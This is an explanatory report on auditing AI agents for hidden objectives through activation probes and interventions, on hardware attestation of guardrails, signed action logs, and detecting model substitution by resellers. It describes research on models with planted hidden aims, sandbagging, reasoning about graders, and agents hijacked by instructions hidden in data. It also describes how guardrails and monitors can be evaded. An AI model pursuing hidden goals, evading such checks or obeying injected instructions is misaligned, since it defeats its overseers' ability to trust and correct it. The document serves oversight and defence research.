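The three best tools need no access to activations. Tools that use activations helped with the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it for models trained more thoroughly not to confess. Some of these tools produced relevant evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. With the tool meant to increase honesty, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

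A planted objective may also be easier to find than a natural one, because the training that installs it can leave unusually clear traces. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), investigators who could only talk to a model did better the more readily the model stated its planted bias (a correlation of 0.79). A good score in an auditing game can therefore partly reflect how readily the target reveals its objective in conversation.

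### From a reading to an aim

Suppose the travel company's probe correctly predicts 95% of bookings with the partner airline. The labels used to train it recorded which airline the agent booked, and some of the partner bookings were simply the cheapest. The probe therefore detects internal states that come before a partner booking, whatever the reason for it, so its accuracy doesn't show that the agent was aiming for the commission.

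A probe also learns any mistakes in its labels. Jia and Mu trained one to recognise whether a model would ignore an inserted error, correct it or follow it. With labels from a keyword rule, the probe was 99.9% accurate. When they replaced the rule with a better judge and kept the activations the same, accuracy fell to 75.0%. Much of the original accuracy came from the probe reproducing a flaw in the keyword rule.

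Probes also make errors on unfamiliar inputs. In the sandbagging game, double negatives were among the habits that set off false alarms, though they have nothing to do with deception. If the travel company fitted its probe to short trips booked in English, it would have little reason to trust it on a group booking in Portuguese.

Even a reliable reading may show only that a model represents something. An agent that reads a complaint about commissions will represent commissions while handling it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered this when looking for signs that a model believed it was being tested. Their method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was designing a test. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's wrong result and reported its own answer without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception when the model gave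 the answer, but not before. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

It may also be unclear what a pattern of activations does. A pattern that predicts a partner booking might help cause the booking, like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, or it might be a by-product that the model never uses, like the detective's list.

A reading that reveals the reason for an action should help predict what the model would do in different circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the program's variables. Another model saw the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and predicted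 whether the change would affect the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. Their descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

### Changing the activations

The predicting model in that study could only read activations, but researchers usually establish that a model uses a pattern by altering its activations. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern associated with Texas appeared before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model was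 using the pattern, because replacing a by-product should not have changed the answer in this way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a motive. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the English description of one activation and changed "rewarded" to "penalised". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change to the activations had less effect. This is good evidence that information about the reward influenced the choice.

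These experiments show that a reading is more than a correlation, at least for the patterns tested. Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should study internal states rather than written traces by default, but treats evidence from probes alone as only suggestive and gives interventions more weight. Interventions can also fail. Jia and Mu pushed a model's activations along the direction their probe had found, but in 11,556 attempts this did not change how the model responded to inserted errors. Using a combination of eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed an error. The probe may have found a by-product, or the model may use the information in a way that this kind of push does not affect.

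A successful intervention still does not show whether the pattern is an aim. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reward pattern could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that each would respond to the change in the same way. A convincing case for an aim also needs a range of behaviour that the aim predicts, so the travel company would have to vary the circumstances. Suppose removing a pattern stops its agent from booking the partner airline when a cheaper fare is available. The company could then test the intact agent with the commission moved to another airline. If the agent was pursuing the commission, the same pattern should now lead it to book that airline. If it only had a habit of choosing the partner's name, the pattern should still lead it to book the old partner.

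### Who can look inside

Reading a model's activations requires running its weights, the parameters set by training. Anyone can do this with open models such as Qwen or Llama, and Anthropic has released autoencoders for several of them. For a closed model, only the developer and people it gives access to can do this. Anthropic has used these methods on its own models before release. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis Bazzani and Mossing describe from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

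Even the developer has limited compute for reading a model's internal states. An autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes, so Anthropic considers it impractical to cover every token of a long transcript. Simple probes need much less compute, but they cover only the properties that somebody chose to look for. A determined search can fail even with full access, because a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors in some simple models that no feasible inspection would find.

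A detector such as VERITAS does not need the model's weights, because it has another model read the trace. However, it needs the original trace, which OpenAI and Anthropic generally withhold. If the travel company builds its agent on one of their models, neither the company nor its customers can examine the agent's internal states. If the developer reported that it had looked and found no hidden aim, that would be another declaration they could not verify, unless someone independent had been able to repeat the work.

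## Hardware attestation of the software an agent runs

An agent's harness, instructions, tools and reply filters are ordinary software, and a company can prove to outsiders which version it runs even if they cannot examine the model. It does this with an *attestation*, a statement signed by hardware or another trusted component about which program a machine is running. The signature on an agent card, by contrast, shows only who published the card.

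### From loading the code to comparing the hash

Suppose the travel company publishes the code of a *wrapper*, a program that surrounds its agent and blocks any booking the customer has not approved. The company declares that its servers run this wrapper. A customer's phone could check the declaration from a distance, by *remote attestation*:

1. A server loads the wrapper into a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the machine's other programs cannot read or change.
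2. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the loaded code. This hash is the *measurement*.
3. The phone sends a *nonce*, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce together, with a private key that the company cannot read.
5. The phone verifies the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with a *reference value*, the hash that the published wrapper should produce.

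If the company had changed a single line of the wrapper, the two hashes would differ. Without the nonce, the company could run the genuine wrapper for a minute, save the signed statement, and show it to every later customer while running something else.

The usual vocabulary for these exchanges comes from RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023 as an informational document, not a formal standard. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define three main roles:

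- The *attester* is the system under examination, here the server. It produces the evidence.
- The *verifier* judges the evidence against reference values and a policy.
- The *relying party* uses the verdict to decide what to do, such as whether to send passport details.

The customer's phone is both verifier and relying party. If it used a separate verifier, it would need to trust only that verifier's signature instead of keeping keys for every chip maker. The server could then obtain a verdict once and show it to many customers (the "passport" model), or each customer could forward the server's evidence to the verifier (the "background-check" model). The passport model saves work, but the verdict may be out of date by the time a customer sees it.

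Even a fresh nonce proves only that the hardware signed after the phone sent the nonce. The hardware may have measured the wrapper weeks earlier, when the server started, and the measurement may not reflect what has happened to the running program since then.

A program also depends on the software beneath it, so many systems measure in layers. Code in permanent memory measures the program that starts the operating system, which in turn measures the operating system's core, and so on up to the application. Each layer records the next one before handing over control, so a tampered layer cannot erase the record of itself. A *trusted platform module* (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, keeps these records in registers that software can only extend:

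new value = Hash(old value, new measurement).

The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. Nothing measures the lowest layer, so the verifier has to trust it, usually because the manufacturer vouches for it.

A company could still attest to one program and then talk to the customer through another. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, describe this risk and require the attestation exchange to give both sides a shared secret, which ties the rest of the conversation to the attested program. Another solution is to include the conversation in the signed statement.

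### Proving that a filter ran

A customer can compute a reference value only for public code, and companies rarely publish their agents' code. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by attesting only to the *guardrail*, a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies and blocks those that break a rule.

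A public wrapper contains the guardrail. The trusted execution environment (TEE) measures the wrapper, which then loads the company's private agent as secret data that the measurement does not cover. For each question x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a response r. The TEE then signs the wrapper's measurement and Hash(x, r). A user who has the wrapper's code, the question and the response can recompute both values and verify the signature offline. The wrapper's code, which anyone can read, submits a response for signing only after the guardrail has run, so a valid signature shows that the response went through the guardrail.

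The wrapper can also sign Hash(r) alone, but that would be risky for the travel agent. The company could take a proven reply to a question about one ticket, such as "Yes, this fare is refundable", and present it as the answer to a question about another.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model, and deployed it as a chatbot on Telegram. The wrapper ran in an AWS Nitro Enclave, the TEE that Amazon offers on its rented servers. They then tampered with it in three ways:

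| What they changed | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the signed statement | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Hash of question and response | 100 of 100 |

Perfect scores are to be expected here, since hashes and signatures are meant to expose such changes. The test shows that the implementation works as designed, but it does not cover an attacker who exploits a bug while the wrapper is running.

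The TEE slowed the guardrails and the agent's replies by 25% to 38%. The paper reports an average of 34%, although the four measurements it lists average about 30%. In one set of tests, a typical reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing added a tenth of a second, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. These delays would hardly bother someone chatting with a bot.

The price of the machine rose much more, from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents (18.5 times as much), or from about 8 dollars a month to about 140. Most of the increase comes from using a larger server, which is needed because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's whole operating environment in memory. A company that already needed a large server would see a smaller increase.

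### What the filter missed

Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiment, is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and each one it missed could have reached a user with a valid proof attached.

The published scores imply that about 23% of the test examples were unsafe. Of the examples that the filter passed, 13% were unsafe. A user who knows that the filter ran and passed an example can therefore lower the estimated risk from 23% to 13%, on similar examples. Attestation assures the user that the developer did not skip the filter, but it does not make the filter more accurate. The other guardrail, a fact-checking tool called Loki, had a similar weakness, since 26% of the claims it accepted as factual were not.

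A dishonest developer could make the guardrail fail more often than these averages, because the guardrail has to be public for the proof to work, and the developer can study it to find wording it misses. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that passes off false advice as sound by attaching a valid proof. They warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety and advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails that have done well in independent tests.

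The private agent is another weak point because it runs inside the enclave but is not measured. If it can execute commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to text, such as instructions for the model, which the wrapper never executes as code.

GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on outside services, reached over the internet, so the proof covers the code that sent a text to Llama Guard and acted on the verdict, but not Llama Guard itself. The wrapper can check that it is connected to the genuine service, but the user has to decide whether to trust that service to run the promised model. A user who doubted this would need other evidence, for instance from the model's outputs. Running the model inside a TEE would be more direct, and some graphics processors now support attestation, but the hardware would have to measure the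 model's parameters as well as the program that loads them.

### Certifying behaviour instead of a program

Haldar and colleagues argued in 2004, before today's AI agents, that people who ask for attestation want to know how a program will behave but learn only which program is running. They then trust the vendor's claim that it will behave well, but an attested program can still have bugs or be malicious.

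They also thought that lists of approved hashes would become unmanageable. If a program has ten optional patches that users can install in any combination, there are 1,024 legitimate versions, each with its own hash. A verifier would have to list them all or reject some customers for installing a security fix.

Their alternative, *semantic remote attestation*, runs the program on a trusted *virtual machine*, which is software that executes programs written in a portable form, as Java's does. The hardware attests to the virtual machine in the ordinary way. The virtual machine then analyses the program or monitors it as it runs, and reports whether it has a property the remote party cares about, such as being able to reach the network only through a restricted interface. Two quite different programs can pass the same check. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype and used it for a file-sharing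 network and a distributed computing project.

Such analysis can establish less about an agent, because the model's parameters, rather than the readable code around them, decide which tool it calls. Recent proposals concentrate on watching what the agent does, which is more practical.

### Signed records of actions

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, starts with a signed log that records each of an agent's actions, who authorised it and what resulted. An operator who secretly replaced the model or switched off a filter could still produce such a log with valid signatures. Sokolov compares it to a log that an aircraft's crew writes about itself, and proposes adding the equivalent of a sealed flight recorder.

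The method ties each record to the state of the machine. When the agent acts, the system hashes the recorded outcome together with a nonce from the verifier, and the TPM signs that hash along with its registers, one of which contains a measurement of the model. A reviewer can then check both whether the action had permission and whether the machine was in the expected state. The most revealing case is an authorised action on a machine that fails the check, because the log alone would show no problem.

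Sokolov tried four cases:

| What the verifier received | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The expected state and a new nonce | Attested |
| A different measurement in place of the model's | Contested |
| An old signed statement in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome with a genuine signed statement | Rejected |

The experiment used a TPM simulated in software, an invented action record, and a made-up value in place of a real model's hash. It shows that the messages are compatible with one another, but provides no evidence about how well real hardware would resist an operator who wanted to cheat.

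A model's outputs are partly random, so an investigator who reran the travel agent might see it choose a different flight. The signature would still show what state the machine was in when the agent made the original booking.

*Proof of Execution* (2026) goes further by combining the permission for an action, its effect, the sealed history and an attestation in one object, so that an investigator can reconstruct the run from it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) instead requires signatures before the agent acts. In its main example, an agent requests a software release, and a central program refuses it unless three separate systems have confirmed that the tests passed, a reviewer approved the code, and a security scan found no problem. Each confirmation includes an expiry time and the request's number, so the agent cannot reuse one from an earlier release.

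The travel company could use the same scheme for bookings by requiring a signed approval from the customer's phone and a signed fare from the airline. This would prevent unapproved bookings no matter what software the agent ran, as long as the agent had no other way to reach the booking system.

### Checking the configuration in a simulated federation

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines several of these ideas for agents that work across companies. ATI verifies the agent's identity and compares its model, tools and instructions with an approved configuration. It then checks each tool call against a set of rules and records the permitted calls in a signed log. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Deleting the latest entries leaves a shorter but valid chain, so detecting the deletion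 requires an outside copy.

The researchers tested ATI on 14 kinds of attack with five language models. This table shows the share of attempts that failed for the three attacks on the configuration and one that leaves it unchanged.

| Attack | Before the configuration check | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replace a tool with a harmful version | 81% | 100% |
| Change the agent's instructions | 27% | 100% |
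| Hide instructions in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

Even without the check, some attacks failed because the model refused to cooperate. But a replacement model performed its assigned work, so the agents' behaviour did not reveal the substitution. The last row matters most for readers who equate approved software with safe conduct, because an agent can run exactly the approved model, tools and instructions and still follow a malicious instruction on a web page.

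Across all 14 attacks, the share that failed rose from 43% with no protection to 84% with every check on, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before. The models were real, but the eight organisations were simulated inside one program on one computer. The configuration checks were simple comparisons within that program, not signed reports from hardware. In the software that Nguyen and Husain have released for real use, the computer running the agent reports its own configuration. They acknowledge that if someone has taken over that computer, ATI cannot detect a false report, so the signed report is then only a declaration.

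### Comparing actions with an authorised job

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on hijacked agents on supercomputers, where many research groups share storage and processors. An attacker hides instructions in a shared data file, and an agent that reads the file starts to follow them. The agent has a valid login and its user's full permissions, so the usual identity and access checks do not detect the attack.

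The AEGIS system gives each job a profile that lists the files the agent may read, the internet addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system observes the agent's requests to open files, start programs and use the network. Every second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut it off from shared storage, suspend it or end it.

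Li and colleagues ran the full monitoring and checking system on one real machine. They staged four attacks, three times each:

- instructions hidden in a shared data file;
- instructions left in a temporary folder that several users' jobs can read;
- a compromised tool that returns harmful instructions;
- two agents that pass data between them, so that neither looks suspicious alone.

AEGIS detected all 12 attempts, typically after half a second, mostly because the test started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting period. Before detection, the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That is little for a research dataset, but 50 bytes is enough for a password or a passport number. AEGIS therefore limits the damage from a violation but does not prevent the first one.

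The remaining evidence comes from recorded or scripted actions in a controlled test program. AEGIS caught all four attacks, while three of the four alternative defences caught two each and the fourth caught none. However, AEGIS missed one of the attacks, the compromised tool, without an optional component that looks for known malicious instructions and is off by default. AEGIS also raised no false alarms on 42 replayed harmless actions. Even if those actions were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day would trigger many false alarms a day.

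The profile also determines what counts as a violation. For the travel agent, it could permit the airlines' search pages and forbid their booking pages. AEGIS would then report an unauthorised booking within about a second, but the booking request would already have gone out. If the profile allowed bookings, an agent that always chose the partner airline for its commission would never break a rule. Li and colleagues recommend that people review the profiles, including any that a language model drafted from a task description.

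Despite the title, AEGIS does not rely on a TEE or a TPM. Software on the monitored machine produces its signatures, and Li and colleagues assume that the operating system kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler can be trusted. Of the recent systems tested here, only Proof-of-Guardrail obtained its signatures from a real TEE. Systems that try to attest to an agent's conduct have so far run either without protected hardware or on a simulated version of it.

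### What the customer still has to trust

As Sokolov puts it, hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". A customer who accepts a valid attestation from the travel company no longer has to trust the company's word about its software, but has to trust several other things:

- The chip maker. It has to keep the signing keys secret, including in the factory. Anyone who copied a key could sign a statement about a program that never ran.
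- The cloud provider. In Proof-of-Guardrail, Amazon's own software measures the code and protects the keys. Amazon could therefore deceive the customer, though it has less reason to do so than the travel company.
- The reference value. A match shows only that the code is the code somebody approved. If the travel company supplies the reference value for a secret program, the customer learns that the company runs what it chose to run. With public code, the customer or an independent expert can compute the value.
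- The measured code. A program with a security flaw has a perfectly stable hash, and an attacker who exploits the flaw after loading need not change it.
- The verifier. Its software can be faulty too. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a flaw of this kind in Veraison, an open-source verifier. If a verifier fails to check the nonce properly, an old statement may pass as a new one.
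- Physical security. Nobody with access to the machine may interfere with the hardware.

Published physical attacks have undermined the last assumption for recent Intel and AMD processors and for the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, according to SecurityWeek. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, because the company does not design its TEE to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement about the same research, maintains that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD has made at least one exception, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which offers fixes for a different attack that also requires physical access but notes that the company had never promised to prevent it.

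These replies matter most when the party making the claim also owns the machine. If the travel company rents a server in Amazon's data centre, its staff cannot normally get near the hardware, and an attack would need the help of someone who works there. But staff whose honesty is in question could open the case of a server kept in the company's own office. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a verifier may reasonably trust a machine on its own premises and distrust an identical one that belongs to somebody else. They suggest that an owner could act as endorser for its own machines only, so that a verifier need not accept every device from the same manufacturer. A customer of the travel agent could similarly accept attestations only from machines that a cloud provider confirms are in the provider's buildings.

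## Checking which model produced an output

A travel company that rents a language model from a provider sends text and gets text back. The provider names the model on its price list, but nothing in a reply shows which model wrote it. The provider could save money by running a smaller model, or a *quantized* copy of the advertised one, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. It might also switch models during a busy hour without meaning to deceive anyone. Many customers buy through a *relay*, a reseller that forwards requests to other companies' models, and the relay could also switch models.

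In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, using LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a few fixed questions. For 11 of these 24 services, LLMmap identified a different model from the one advertised. For example, one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

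In trials where Zhang and colleagues knew the true model, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutes. At that false-alarm rate, false alarms would account for about one of the 11 mismatches at most. But four of the 11 services seemed to supply a more expensive model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a cheating reseller would have little reason to do that. LLMmap may mistake one model for a closely related one more often than it did in the trials.

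A match does not guarantee normal performance either. LLMmap matched all three services sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash to that model, but they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The scores alone do not explain the difference.

### What the text gives away

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, April 2025) tested the methods then available, mostly against quantized copies.

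| Method | Substitutions it can catch | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on each model's writing | Different model families (about 98% accuracy in earlier work) and different sizes in one family (about 80%) | Quantized copies: 49% to 52%, when guessing would give 50% |
| Ask the model what it is | A different family, if the model answers truthfully | Size and precision: under 5% success. A hidden instruction can also make a model give another name |
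| Compare benchmark scores | Much weaker models: Llama 3 8B scored 15 points below the 70B version on MMLU | Quantized copies: 77.8% for Llama 3 70B, against 78.2% for the original |
| Compare samples of answers | Some large quantized models, if they handle every request | Small quantized models, and large ones that handle only 20% of requests |
| Compare token probabilities | Quantization and small version changes | Many providers withhold the probabilities, which also vary a little with software and chips |

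A provider can also defeat any fixed set of test questions by recognising them and sending only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined provider, and considered hardware attestation with trusted execution environments more promising.

The test that compares samples of answers comes from *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

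MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are answers from a trusted copy of the model, y and y′ are answers from the service, E is an average over many pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are, for instance by counting positions where their tokens match. If the service runs the same model, its answers resemble the trusted copy's as closely as they resemble one another, so the result is near zero. To judge whether the result is too large, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and checks how often a random split gives a value at least as large. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, the test wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest services and missed 18.7% of substitutes.

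### Five questions, fifty times each

A test from October 2026 is cheap because it needs only very short answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as a random number. Models have favourites, and these differ from model to model. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted copy and 50 from the relay, which takes 250 requests. For each prompt, the test statistic is

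χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count,

where the expected counts assume that both sources have the same preferences.

Suppose the trusted copy answers "7" in 700 of 1,000 cases and the relay in 25 of 50. Together they answer "7" 69% of the time, so the expected counts of "7" are about 690 for the copy and 35 for the relay. χ² is 8.9, and an honest relay would produce a value at least that large only about 0.3% of the time. This probability, 0.003, is the *p-value*.

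The tester then averages tan[π(0.5 − p)] over the five prompts and converts the average back into a single p-value. The formula turns a small p-value into a large number, so one revealing prompt can outweigh several uninformative ones. If the other four prompts each had a p-value of 0.5, the combined p-value would be 0.014, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. This helps when a relay recognises some of the prompts and answers them with the genuine model.

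Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways one of 16 models could pose as another. For the four models they examined at different budgets, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct at 50 answers per prompt. This average covers 15 substitutes for every honest service, so false alarms hardly affect it. The threshold allows one false alarm in 20 audits, so a customer who audited an honest relay daily should expect about 18 a year. For the same four models, an audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents, and the reusable reference answers cost 6 to 96 cents.

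The method doesn't need access to the weights, but it needs a trusted source of the same model. For a closed model, that source is the developer's own service. A customer can compare a relay with OpenAI's own service, but can't use the method to check whether OpenAI runs the model it names. Without a trusted source, a customer can still test whether a service has changed since an earlier test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make this cheap enough for routine monitoring.

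A relay that runs the right model can still fail the test if it adds its own instructions or changes a setting, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish these cases from substitution. If a relay substitutes a model for only part of its traffic, they can estimate the share from the answers, though they have shown this only in simulations. The estimate covers only the requests in the audit, and a relay that recognises the audit can treat ordinary customers differently.

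### Why the same model gives different numbers

Someone who has the model's weights can check an answer by repeating the computation. But the result may differ slightly even if the same model produced the answer, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

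Different chips group their additions differently. On a single chip, the grouping can depend on the *batch size*, the number of requests that the server processes together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and the rest of the text then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always took its most likely token.

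Engineers can make the additions run in a fixed order, but this reduces throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss at about 61.5% for an early version and 34% for a later one, though other estimates are lower. *Vosti* (2026) includes computer-checked proofs that batching and scheduling cannot alter its results for a fixed model and set-up. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for one type of layer.

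### Recomputing within a tolerance

Most services do not fix the order of calculations, so a checker has to allow for small differences. With *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider keeps a 258-byte record of the largest activations for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations. This is faster than generating the text, because a model can process existing tokens all at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model with the help of untrusted computers, used TOPLOC for spot checks and found them up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

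TOPLOC reports detecting every change of model, prompt or precision tested, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found its single fixed threshold too coarse for small changes such as quantization. Activation records also can't show that the model wrote the text. A provider could pass off its own words as the model's by running them through the genuine model and recording the activations, although this would save no computing.

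To close this gap, Karvonen and colleagues also check the random draw that selects each token. Many systems add a random number g, scaled by a setting called the temperature (T), to the model's score ℓ for each token, and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a *seed*, so a checker with the same seed can reproduce them. If v is the token that the checker's copy would pick and c is the one the provider reported, the discrepancy is

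δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c).

The discrepancy is zero when the two tokens agree, as they do more than 98% of the time for an honest provider. A discrepancy of 0.01 looks like rounding, while one of 3 suggests a different model or setting. The checker averages the discrepancies over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

The test with seeds could separate a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second version compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy, but the provider has to send extra data. Adjusting the temperature can hide a quantized copy from a simpler test based on average token probabilities, but it did not work against the test with seeds.

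The provider has to accept the customer's seed and disclose how it draws tokens. A customer can avoid both requirements by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, but a dishonest provider could then use the genuine model for those requests only.

### Recomputing exactly

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that a checker with the right records needs no tolerance for numerical differences. When Cankaya fixed the chip type, weights, software versions, division of work among chips and batch size, two widely used inference programs, unmodified, gave identical results every time. The exceptions were some quantized models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

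The checker does not need the same chips as the provider either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. With exact matching, any discrepancy means some part of the provider's record is wrong. The program does not yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use.

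Exact recomputation is slow, so the checker would check a random sample of records. If a provider falsifies a share p of its records, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is 96%. Zhou uses the same formula in reverse to work out how much cheating could have gone unnoticed. After 100 passed checks, a customer can be 95% confident that the provider deviates in less than 3% of cases. But sampling is likely to miss rare deviations. If the provider tampered with one booking in a million, 3,200 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding an altered one.

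### Checking hidden states without a full rerun

*SVIP* (2024) lets the customer check which model produced an answer without running a large model. The provider returns some of the model's internal states with each answer, and a small trained model, combined with a secret, tests whether those states came from the requested model. SVIP missed fewer than 5% of substitutes and wrongly rejected fewer than 3% of genuine answers, and each check took less than a hundredth of a second.

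A provider might serve customers from a cheaper model and use the advertised one only to answer checks. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) addresses this by requiring the provider to commit to a record of the model's internal features before the provider learns what the checker will ask.

SVIP is for open models, and recomputation normally requires the weights. For closed models, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recomputing sampled parts of the computation inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the customer can check them without seeing the weights.

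### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For a language model, it has three steps:

1. Commitment. The developer publishes a short value calculated from the weights. Nobody can feasibly find different weights that fit it.
2. Proof. The provider runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights turn this input into this output. Typically, the system rewrites the computation as equations and tests them at random points, where a false equation almost always fails.
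3. Check. The customer verifies the proof and confirms that the commitment belongs to the named model.

*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately. A hash of each layer's output links its proof to the next layer's proof, and many computers can work on the proofs in parallel.

Proving a model's computation is still far slower than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is mainly about proving how a model was trained, but it also includes proofs of ordinary computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) proved parts of the computation of a much larger model.

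| System | Model size (parameters) | What it proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 billion | Main operations, 512 tokens | 16 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 1 to 2 billion | Main operations, 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Main operations, 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One complete inference | 388 seconds |
| Lim and Yong | 1.1 billion | All 47 parts, 8 tokens | 1,256 seconds |
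| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts, 8 tokens | 1,259 seconds |

The systems in the table differ in hardware and coverage, so it is a poor guide to which is fastest. Checking a proof is much quicker than generating one, and took 2.4 seconds for zkLLM and 46 seconds for Lim and Yong's largest model.

Lim and Yong handled a model with 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of its 163 parts. The provider first commits to the values passed between all the parts. The checker then selects the first part, the last part and three of the other 161 at random for proof. A single false part among those 161 therefore has a 1.9% chance of being selected, and catching a repeated fault with 95% probability would take 160 separate audits. The random choice must come from a source outside the provider, after the commitment. If the provider could calculate the choice in advance, it could keep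 trying false values until the sample missed them. On a small model, each attempt took about a hundredth of a second.

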